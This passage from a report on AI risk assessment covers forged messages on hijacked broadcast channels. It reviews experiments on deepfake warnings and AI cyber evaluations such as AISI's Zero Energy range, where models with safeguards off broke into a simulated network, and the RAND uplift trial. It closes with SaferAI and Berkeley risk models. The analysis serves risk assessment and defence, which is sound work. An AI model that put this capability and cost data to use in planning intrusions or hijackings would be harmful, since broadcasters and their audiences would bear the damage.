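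A conversation also persuades people differently from a broadcast. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence. A forged presidential order contains hardly any facts and relies on the president's authority. It also can't answer a doubtful viewer's objections, as a chatbot can throughout a conversation.

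The researchers acknowledge that they tested only text and did not examine AI-generated deceptive content for influence campaigns. Google DeepMind has released the materials for such studies, so another team could keep the measures of action and replace the chatbot with a news clip.

### Warnings, corrections and denials

The supposed source of a forgery usually denies it, often within the hour. The closest experimental evidence on the effect of such denials comes from studies of warnings and fact-checks. These generally reduce belief in a fake but do not eliminate it.

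*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a local politician. Some first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. The warning made viewers think the politician less guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did.

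In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction affected guilt ratings more than the warning did, explaining about 10% of the variation compared with 6%. The warning reduced belief much more when the witness seemed credible, perhaps because there was more belief to remove. Even together, the warning and the damaging introduction only halved the deepfake's effect, compared with the credible witness and no warning.

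The experiment found a real interaction effect involving a deepfake, but the interaction was between credibility and a warning rather than between a source and a medium. The researchers didn't test a written version of the witness's accusation, so they couldn't show what the video added. They also varied the reputation of the person in the video, whereas a hijack exploits the reputation of the channel.

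The result is mildly encouraging for Ukraine 24 and other trusted broadcasters, because it suggests that warnings work well when the speaker is credible. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) complicates this, because if labels help most among people who dislike the speaker, they may help least among a president's supporters, who are most likely to obey a forged order. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since people can trust a witness without being loyal to her.

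Fact-checks also help. Hameleers, Powell and colleagues found that a rebuttal made the false tweets less credible, even among people inclined to agree with them. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks worked about equally well on text, AI-generated images and video. If that also holds for deepfakes on hijacked channels, a broadcaster would not need a special kind of correction. But labels in a social media feed may do less. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues tested AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes, and their title, *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, suggests that none of these solves the problem easily.

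A denial is at a disadvantage to a warning because it comes after the lie and contradicts something people have already seen. In a fourth experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues found that people rated a headline as less true if they had recently seen a similar headline with a conflicting meaning, whichever source it came from. A true report that follows a forged one could also seem less true. A good denial would do better than a bare contradiction because it can explain that someone broke into the channel.

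Corrections can also lose their effect over time or become separated from the forgery. In 2018, a fictional video of a nuclear war, made to look like a BBC broadcast, spread on WhatsApp without its disclaimer, and the BBC had to issue a clarification. Vaccari and colleagues note that the same clip spread again four years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

None of these experiments tests a denial from the organisation whose channel carried the lie, so they can't show whether viewers would trust it again. Spearing and colleagues did find that people who had been warned the witness might be a deepfake also rated the narrator's introduction as less reliable, especially when the narrator had presented the fake witness as a respected doctor. A broadcaster that has unwillingly presented a forged president might lose trust in the same way, even if every viewer accepts that the president never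 gave the order. However, the finding was exploratory, and the narrator was a stranger, not a channel that people had watched for years.

### How much room the source leaves for AI

The sceptics' best explanation for these results is that people decide whether to trust the source and then pay little attention to the medium. If so, a typed lie on a trusted channel would do nearly all the harm that a deepfake could. The student experiments and the false bitcoin announcement both fit this explanation well. The detection test implies that adding a video could even make a forgery less likely to succeed.

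Yet a trusted source leaves plenty of room for other factors to affect belief. British WhatsApp users were still unsure, on average, about false messages with the BBC's name on them, and a convincing video might have persuaded some of them. The experiments have also mostly used claims that people normally read, such as headlines about health or climate change. Hijackers also favor lies that work as text, so the experiments don't correct for that bias. Nobody has compared soldiers' responses to a typed surrender order and a good deepfake of the same order.

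The effects of source and medium on people's actions may not be additive, even if their effects on belief are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people act on a false order only if they are nearly certain it is real, and that 2.3% of an audience would act on a typed order from an unknown account. A trusted channel raises everyone's belief by half a standard deviation, and a video raises it by a fifth of one. If belief follows a bell curve, 6.7% would act on the typed order from the trusted channel, 3.6% on the video from the unknown account and 9.7% on the video from the trusted channel. The separate increases add up to 5.7 percentage points, but the combined increase is 7.4, about 30% more. The same thing happens whenever only a small, very confident minority acts. An experiment that measured average belief would find no interaction and so miss the extra harm.

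For everyday claims, the evidence supports giving most of the weight to the channel and a small, uncertain amount to the synthetic media. It doesn't show that a deepfake makes a hijack several times worse, so it doesn't justify multiplying the two. AI could add much more when an order or confession depends on a familiar face or voice, and no experiment described here sets an upper limit on that effect.

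## Cyber capability tests and uplift studies: where they stop

Experiments on belief suggest that most of a forged message's effect comes from the channel that carries it. If so, AI could do the most damage by making channels easier to take over. By December 2026 the best models could break into a well-defended simulated company without human help. But tests of this ability end once the model is in, so a model gets the same score whether the network belongs to a broadcaster or a food manufacturer.

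### What counts as success

Evaluators mainly use three designs:

| Design | What counts as success | When the test ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated hacking task | The model finds a hidden item or exploits one flaw | The model solves the task or runs out of time |
| Simulated company network | The model gains control of a chosen part of the network | The model gains that control or uses up its budget |
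| Human uplift trial | People with AI complete more tasks than people without it | Participants finish or run out of time |

Isolated tasks cost little to run and are easy to score. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators tell the model exactly what to look for, while a real attacker has to work that out. Models' training data may also have included published solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to adapt public tasks of this kind. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these tasks were too simple and represented defenders' monitoring poorly, so AISI began building simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.

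Isolated tasks have also become too easy to tell the best models apart. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on isolated network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger on AISI's hardest simulated network, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

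Of these designs, only human trials measure uplift directly, and they are rare. The Frontier Model Forum lists more than 40 public evaluations of AI's offensive cyber abilities, and only two, both from Meta, include an uplift study.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of earlier ranges planted a weakness for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find its own way into a network with no planted route. AISI spent five months building the range with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

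Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample, and would not be surprising if the true success rate were about 80%. But progress has been quick. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

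Some of the test conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion. A network setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first getting through the outer ones, so the results don't show that they could have managed that stage. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. But AISI thinks bigger budgets, better software around the model or a person steering it could all improve the results.

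The lack of active defenders probably matters most. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, first without defenders and then against AI defenders. The attackers' success rates were 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. In one military scenario, the attacker took none of the 15 computers. Both sides used earlier models, so the numbers don't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, but such a large drop makes it hard to treat Zero Energy's 100% as a forecast of real-world success.

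Real defenders also miss intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which US government testers gained deep control of networks at two organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion than AISI about GPT-6 Astra, finding no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two may define "hardened" differently, since the Frontier Model Forum notes little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. Irregular also found that the model was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection (52% success versus 51%). An attacker who wants to hijack a channel has to stay unnoticed until the message goes out, but Zero Energy had no defenders to evade.

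### People with and without AI

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results are not an estimate of uplift. To measure uplift, the institute had commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave hacking challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. The main measure was whether participants completed three attacks from start to finish.

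The researchers found mostly small and statistically insignificant uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. With about 78 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of around 16 points if half of all participants succeeded. It could produce a larger gap among the novices, who were only part of the sample. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the trial can't show much about uplift on them.

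AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Safeguards also limited this help. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused.

The results were out of date a month after they appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and correct its own mistakes, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It was given simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. The human participants had been given up to eight hours.

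This work had no new control group, so it was not a second trial, but the original participants without AI provide a rough comparison. It suggests that a novice's uplift on these tasks had gone from doubtful to very large. The earlier trial had measured how well people could use a chatbot's advice. When an agent does the work itself, a novice's uplift is close to the agent's full ability. Sperisen and colleagues caution that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

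### After the break-in

In Zero Energy, a model succeeded when it gained administrative control of the part of the network used for research. If AISI had made the fictional company a television station, the same result would not show whether the model could put a false message on air, how long the message would stay up, or whether the audience would believe it. Control of a station's office computers does not necessarily include control of its broadcasts. An intruder who can put out a false message may have five minutes before staff notice, as with the false article on Lithuania's TV3 website, or 37, as with the false Putin address on Mir.

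A hard test can also make hijacking look more difficult than it is. The person who announced the false bitcoin approval needed only one social media account, and Ghostwriter's operators repeatedly got into a local news site in Kaunas. Neither target was much like a hardened corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't help someone take over a small station. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, which AISI's results support, has the same limitation because OpenAI defines it by what a model can do to hardened targets.

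The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends that each scenario in a threat model specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It also suggests linking scenarios to particular tests. A company that wrote a scenario about a hijacked news agency would then have a reason to design a test for it.

The Forum suggests the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya, a destructive attack of 2017, as historical precedents. Both programs spread from computer to computer and disabled them. An analyst who started from these examples would probably think about broken machines rather than the kind of diplomatic crisis that the Qatar news agency hack brings to mind.

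The Forum's list of abilities to test includes deception only as a means of gaining initial access. For example, evaluators might measure whether a model can persuade someone to open a malicious attachment. The Forum also advises developers to consider how capabilities interact and increase risk, but the five capabilities it refers to are all parts of an intrusion: planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, writing malware, gaining further access and attacking a hardened target autonomously.

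### Leaving the consequences to a later stage

The people who build these tests could reasonably reply that their job is only to measure access. They can score access the same way every time, and the result is useful for assessing ransomware, espionage and sabotage as well as hijacked broadcasts. Adding an imaginary audience to Zero Energy would make the test less precise without making it much more realistic. It would be better to have one team estimate how easily a model can break in and another estimate what an intruder could do next.

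This is a good division of labour if the first team gives the second what it needs. At present it gives only part of that:

| What the second team needs | What Zero Energy provides |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of success against different kinds of target | Results for one small network |
| Effect of active defenders | Not tested |
| Cost and time per attempt | Medians and the fastest run |
| Whether the intruder could publish, and for how long | Not tested |
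| Results for the same attacker without AI | Not tested |

Separate success rates for each kind of target matter because the easiest channels to take over are often not the ones people trust most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of getting into a local news site, where a false message would do 1 unit of harm, and a 5% chance of getting into a national broadcaster, where it would do 100. The expected harm is 0.5 units for an attempt on the news site and 5 for an attempt on the broadcaster, an average of 2.75 per attempt. Someone who had only the average success rate (27.5%) and the average harm (50.5 units) would multiply them and get about 13.9, roughly five times too much.

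Evaluators could supply the missing information about publishing without simulating any viewers. They could mark which simulated systems in a cyber range send messages to the public, then record whether the model gained control of one and for how long. The duration would be meaningful only if the range included defenders. Evaluators would then give the results to whoever estimates the harm of a forged message on a channel that an attacker already controls.

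### Cheaper break-ins

AI might increase the harm from hijacked channels mainly by making hijackings more common. In an invented example, there are ten hijackings a year, all with typed messages, and each does 100 units of harm. If AI let every intruder add a convincing video that made the message 20% more harmful, the yearly total would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. If AI instead made break-ins easy enough to double the number of hijackings, the total would rise to 2,000. The video would have to double the harm of each message to match that, and the experiments on belief don't suggest an effect that large for ordinary claims.

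With both changes, the total would be 2,400, which is 200 more than you would get by adding the separate increases. So there can be an interaction effect over a year even if a forgery adds the same 20% to every attack.

Zero Energy suggests that break-ins could become very cheap. Even if defenders stopped four out of five attempts, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would spend about $840 per success. The real cost is probably higher, because a failed attempt can alert the target and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards.

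The groups with the most to gain are those that already make propaganda but can't hack. For example, whoever ran the Soldier's Truth Facebook page is not known to have hacked anything. Russian military intelligence has had skilled hackers for years, so saving a few thousand dollars is unlikely to change its plans.

The newsroom in Kaunas got much faster at finding fake articles with practice. If hijackings became common, other newsrooms would presumably become more alert too, and audiences slower to believe startling announcements. Each hijacking might then do less harm, but people might also doubt genuine emergency messages.

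Break-ins that AI makes easier can also fall outside the definition of a combined attack. If someone uses an AI agent to break into a news agency's systems and then types a false report by hand, the operation doesn't count because it involves no synthetic media. An assessor who looked only for deepfakes on hijacked channels would conclude that AI had played no part, even if the intruder could not have got in without it.

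### Why test scores do not predict attacks

A model's success on a cyber range shows what an attacker could do under those conditions, but doesn't measure how many people will try. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Models were clearly capable of real intrusions by then, since models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer.

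In early November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true. Attackers may have started using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Or the total may have risen too recently for the earlier assessment to include it.

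*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency adds that the weaknesses involved are not new and that the tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The number of attacks therefore seems to depend at least as much on which tools are cheap and easy to get as on what the strongest model can do in a laboratory. Scores on AISI's hardest range alone would direct a forecaster to the wrong models.

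It is also unclear how many of the additional intruders would want to broadcast anything. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to fundamentally change their goals. If that is right, most will still want money or secrets, and hijackings will increase roughly in proportion to total intrusions.

An increase like that would be hard to detect. If the average were three major hijackings a year, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing six or more in a year even if the underlying rate had not changed. It could easily take several years to distinguish a real doubling from chance.

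## Risk models: how to count a combined attack

Until enough incident reports accumulate, analysts have to estimate an attack's harm from its components. Risk models multiply how often people attempt the attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. The most detailed public models of AI-enabled cyberattacks don't include forged broadcasts, but the same calculation works for them. It shows how much harm separate ratings can miss and when they exaggerate it.

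### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, argues that capability thresholds measure the source of a risk and not the risk itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the organisation's alternative, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to hacking. The starting point is a formula for the harm that one type of attack does in a year:

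expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The method has six steps, and SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies shows how they work:

1. **Choose a scenario.** The researchers combine a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They keep combinations that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Here, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees.
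2. **Break it into risk factors.** These are the four terms of the formula. The researchers split the chance of success into stages taken from ATT&CK, the catalogue of intruders' techniques, and include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline without AI.** They use historical data, mostly from before criminals had adopted AI widely, and a specialist checks the result.
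4. **Choose indicators of AI's ability.** From about two dozen benchmarks, they picked Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward.
5. **Ask experts how much AI would help.** A typical question is how likely the gang would be to get through one stage with an AI model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. Nine specialists each made about 50 such estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For each one they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range.
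6. **Simulate the total.** A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times with different experts. The result is a range of possible losses, not a single figure.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage captures interaction effects between the stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion has five stages and an attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each one. The whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises every stage to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, a gain of 26 percentage points. Testing AI's help at each stage alone and adding the results would give only 20 points. SaferAI's models multiply the stages, so they already allow for these effects within an intrusion, but they don't extend the multiplication to what the intruder publishes afterwards.

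### Nine models and no broadcast

SaferAI built nine models:

| Scenario | Attacker | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice fraud | Lone amateur | A redirected payment |
| Data theft | One to three people | Payment for not releasing the data |
| Sale of access | One to three people | Money for stolen passwords |
| Knocking services offline | About ten professionals | Disruption, sometimes a ransom |
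| Ransomware, small companies | About ten people | A ransom of about $100,000 |
| Ransomware, large companies | About ten people | A ransom of about $1 million |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading hacking institution | Local blackouts |
| Sabotage of a major power company | Leading hacking institution | About a million customers without power |
| Espionage | Top state unit | Weapons designs |

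In seven of the nine risk models, SaferAI estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. The estimated increase was largest for invoice fraud, because AI is good at writing personalised emails and researching victims. The increases came sometimes from more attackers, sometimes from a higher success rate and sometimes from larger losses per successful attack.

In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. This is partly an artefact of how SaferAI made the estimates. Human experts worked on only one model, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and its ranges were often narrower than the baseline's. A range that leaves out a few extremely expensive attacks has a lower average, even if the typical attack costs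 the same.

Both groups estimated the small-company model, so their results can be compared. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Because this gap is so large, the eight other models are useful for showing how AI might increase losses, but not for predicting by how much. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

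The results are also out of date. The researchers separately estimated losses for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and these were significantly higher. The higher estimates are probably a better guide to the models of December 2026, given how well those models do on simulated networks.

None of the nine models includes a false public message sent through a hijacked channel. The closest is invoice fraud, in which a criminal gets into a company's inbox and changes the details on a genuine invoice so that the money goes to a different account. As with a tainted leak, the payer trusts the invoice because most of it is real. But the model counts only the redirected money, and the fraud deceives only one company.

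In the two sabotage models, the attackers want to damage public confidence as well as the power supply. SaferAI acknowledges that cyberattacks can do psychological, reputational and physical harm, but for simplicity it measures all harm in US dollars, so public fear would count only to the extent that it cost money.

The omission is unsurprising given how SaferAI chose its scenarios. It favoured attacks with a long history, and there are only a few known hijackings of major channels a year. It also placed the communications sector, which presumably includes broadcasters, among targets for espionage, and its only model for that group covers the theft of weapons designs. These choices are reasonable for a project with time to build nine models of economic loss. SaferAI also warns that the nine don't add up to total cyber risk, and treating them as a total would count the risk from hijacked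 broadcasts as zero.

The method could accommodate a tenth model. Murray and colleagues designed it to cover harmful manipulation as well as hacking, and they point out that a capability may be of little concern alone but of more concern alongside another. SaferAI met a similar problem in its model of people who sell stolen passwords, because most of the harm happens later, when a buyer uses the passwords. The researchers could only approximate that harm, and they suggest linking the model to the ransomware one. An intrusion model could feed a model of public deception in the same way, but the deception model would need a different indicator, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures whether people believe a forgery.

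### Berkeley's phishing network

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each factor, or node, to the factors it affects. Each node has a set of possible states, whose probabilities depend on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. In the UC Berkeley report *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend using these networks to set thresholds. They object that current thresholds treat an AI model as either risky or safe, with no probabilities in between.

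Their example is phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into revealing information or opening something harmful. The nodes include the AI's command of language, how credible the message is and the share of attacks that defences detect. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a filter lets through 20% of well-written phishing emails and 10% of clumsy ones, and employees open 50% of the well-written emails that get through and 20% of the clumsy ones. A well-written email then has a 10% chance of success and a clumsy one has a 2% chance. If AI raises the well-written share from 30% to 90%, the overall success rate rises from 4.4% to 9.2%. If the filter later improved, an analyst could change only its pass rates and recalculate the overall success rate.

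Jackson and colleagues also review evidence that could go into such a network. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of fully automated AI phishing emails, the same rate as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. The uplift was therefore 42 percentage points for an attacker who would otherwise have sent ordinary emails, and zero for one who could hire an expert. In the same study, an AI model used for defence detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms, so a network that included only the attacker's tools would greatly overestimate the risk.

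Deepfakes seem to have their own branch in the Berkeley diagram, next to phishing. But Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks that mix channels. An employee might get a text from the bank, then an email from the boss that mentions the text, then a phone call confirming both. Each message makes the others more believable, and a network can represent this with arrows from all of them to the employee's belief.

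The same structure suits a combined attack. A node for whether a viewer believes a message would have arrows from the type of channel and the type of forgery. It would need a separate probability for each combination, so the analyst wouldn't have to decide in advance whether the effects add or multiply. The probabilities would be hard to find, though, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for deriving them from test results.

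### What adding the risks leaves out

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hijacked channels do 1 unit of harm a year without AI. Suppose also that AI triples the number of successful channel intrusions and raises the share of viewers who believe the message by half.

| What AI changes | Calculation | Yearly harm | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | – |
| Intrusions only | 1 × 3 | 3 | 2 |
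| Belief only | 1 × 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 × 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

A cyber team that assumed typed messages would report an increase of 2, and a manipulation team that assumed the old number of intrusions would report 0.5. These add up to 2.5, but the true increase is 3.5. The difference of 1 comes from the more believable messages in the extra intrusions, which neither team counted.

More generally, if AI raises intrusions by a fraction *a* and belief by a fraction *b*, the total increase is *a* + *b* + *ab*. Adding two separate assessments leaves out *ab*. In this example, *ab* is 2 × 0.5 = 1, or 29% of the total increase.

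Separate assessments can miss even more than in this example, where the cyber team counts what happens after the message goes out. If the team left out the audience and counted only stolen data and repairs, it would report nothing for this harm. The sum would be 0.5, and the company would miss 3 of the 3.5 units, a larger error than adding where it should multiply.

Multiplying can go wrong too. It is justified only under conditions that a real assessment would have to check:

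- **Every hijacking uses the better forgery.** If only one in three did, the yearly harm would be 3.5 and the increase would be 2.5, exactly what the separate assessments gave.
- **The extra intrusions reach similar audiences.** If AI mostly opened up small websites, where a false message did a quarter of the usual harm, the total would be 2.25 instead of 4.5.
- **AI adds the same proportion to belief on a hijacked channel as it did in the test.** If the test used an anonymous account, this is a guess.
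- **Harm is proportional to belief.** A rumour about a bank may do little until enough depositors believe it, and then cause a run. Multiplying average belief would underestimate harm of that kind.
- **More attacks don't make viewers and newsrooms more alert.** SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, which it lists as a limitation.

The first two conditions are about attackers, so incident reports and capability tests could help check them. Answering the question about belief requires an experiment.

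### A study with two factors

A two-factor study would vary both the source and the forgery. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups and show each group the same false claim. These results are invented:

| Share who believe the claim | Human-made forgery | AI-made forgery | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary source | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Trusted source | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

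Researchers who tested only the ordinary source would conclude that AI adds 4 points. AI would add 15 points on a hijacked channel, so they would miss nearly three-quarters of that effect.

In relative terms, though, AI's effect is almost the same in both rows, raising belief by 40% for the ordinary source and 37.5% for the trusted one. A model that multiplied the two separate effects would predict 10% × 4 × 1.4 = 56% for the combination, close to the actual 55%, so these results would justify multiplying. Researchers should state their scale when they report an interaction effect, because the one here is large in percentage points but almost absent in ratios.

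Now suppose that belief in the trusted source's message is 60% for the human-made forgery and 61% for the AI-made one. AI adds only 1 point, perhaps because nearly everyone who could be persuaded already trusts the source. The test on an ordinary account found 4 points, so it overstates what AI adds here. Multiplying would overstate it far more, predicting 84% belief. Experiments with ordinary pictures have found no sign that source and medium reinforce each other, so this outcome is at least as plausible as the first one.

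For a fair comparison, the human-made forgery should be the best a person could reasonably make without generative AI, such as a well-written statement or an actor's recording. If researchers used a clumsy one, they would credit AI with the difference between good and bad work. They should also measure whether participants take a small action with a real cost, such as giving up part of a bonus.

Such a study has to deceive people briefly, so it needs safeguards. Before consenting, participants should learn that some of the news they see may be false and that they can leave at any time without losing their payment. The researchers need not tell them which items are false. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and the false claim should be about something mundane, such as a change to water bills, not an emergency.

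The outlets, people and places should all be fictional, so that no participant leaves with a false memory of a real president and a leaked clip would do little damage. Participants could spend a few days using an invented local news service that reports accurately on an invented town, to give them some reason to trust it. They still wouldn't trust it as much as a channel they had watched for twenty years, so the study would probably underestimate how much a real hijacked channel adds, and it might miss an interaction that appears only when trust is very high.

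The researchers should debrief participants immediately afterward by identifying the false item, explaining how they made it and asking whether participants still believe any part of it. They should check again a week later, because a fake can affect people even when they know it is fake. They do not need to make the forgery more persuasive or release it outside the study.

The number of participants needed depends on what the researchers hope to rule out. For a standard 80% chance of detecting the 11-point interaction in the first set of results, they would need about 450 people per group, or 1,800 in total. Detecting the 3-point interaction in the other direction would take about 6,000 per group, or 24,000 in total. A study of 2,000 people could therefore show that AI makes a hijacked channel much more dangerous, but a null result wouldn't show that AI's effect is the same for both sources.

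### What an assessment should include

An assessment should compare the attack with the same attack without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that many companies compare a new model with older ones, which can make a growing risk look acceptable at every step. Suppose the attack causes 1 unit of harm a year without AI, 4 with last year's model and 4.5 with the new one. The new model adds 12.5% to the existing harm, but AI as a whole has added 350%. The larger figure measures AI's full effect, though a company deciding whether to release the model also needs the smaller one.

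Even careful risk models use different baselines. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses a baseline of "no further improvements in AI". That suits its question about future models, but it leaves out whatever risk existing AI has already added, so the report's figures can't be compared directly with SaferAI's.

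The assessment should also specify the kind of channel hijacked, because "a hijacked news source" could be a local website with 200 readers or the only station still broadcasting in a war. The team should give the size of the audience, how far people rely on the channel for urgent news, and whether its real operators can reach them another way. It doesn't need to name a particular station.

Time to correction belongs in the calculation because some harms happen much faster than others. A simple model assumes that the harm approaches its maximum at a steady proportional rate. The share done after a time *T* is then 1 − e^(−*T*/*k*), where *k* is the time it takes to reach 63% of the maximum. With invented values of 5 minutes for a market and 2 hours for an evacuation, the shares are:

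| Time to correction | Market | Evacuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 12% |
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 39% |

If an intruder delays the denial from 15 minutes to an hour, the harm from a false evacuation order more than triples, but the harm from a false market announcement grows little because nearly all of the market reaction happens in the first 15 minutes. A broadcaster that practised issuing denials through a second channel could therefore prevent much of the evacuation harm but little of the market harm. The model leaves out people who never hear the denial or don't believe it, and a full assessment would have to include them.

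The cyber and manipulation teams should work from the same scenario. Otherwise the cyber team might estimate the chance of breaking into a small website while the manipulation team tests belief in a national broadcaster, and the product of their figures would describe an attack that neither had studied. They also need a common unit, such as the number of people who act on the message. This worksheet, with invented numbers, produces the same 4.5-fold rise as before:

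| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Who estimates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts on national broadcasters per year | 20 | 40 | Cyber team |
| Chance that the intruder publishes a message | 10% | 15% | Cyber team |
| People who see it before the correction | 100,000 | 100,000 | Both teams |
| Share of them who act on it | 0.2% | 0.3% | Manipulation team |
| People who act on a false message per year | 400 | 1,800 | Owner of the total |

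One person should be responsible for the bottom row. That person would check that both teams assumed the same channel and the same time to correction, decide whether multiplying is justified, and sign the result. The EU Code already requires companies to judge their overall systemic risk, so the task would fit an existing duty.

The owner also needs the authority to act on the total. If the cyber team accepts a doubling of attempts and the manipulation team accepts a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, neither has a reason to ask for more safeguards, even though 1,400 more people a year are acting on false messages.

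### Double counting and other objections

The combined figure should replace the separate figures for hijacked channels. If the owner added the combined increase of 3.5 to the separate increases of 2 and 0.5 and reported 6, the assessment would count the same harm twice. The teams would still report other harms separately, such as ransomware and deepfakes on social media. Counting both the broadcaster's repair bill and the audience's panic is correct because they are different harms.

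Companies may still want to know how much of the total belongs to each team. SaferAI divides credit among its risk factors with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI applies the method to logarithms, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the example, intrusions get ln 3 ÷ ln 4.5, or 73% of the credit, and belief gets 27%. The shares always add up to 100%, so the company can divide responsibility without counting anything twice.

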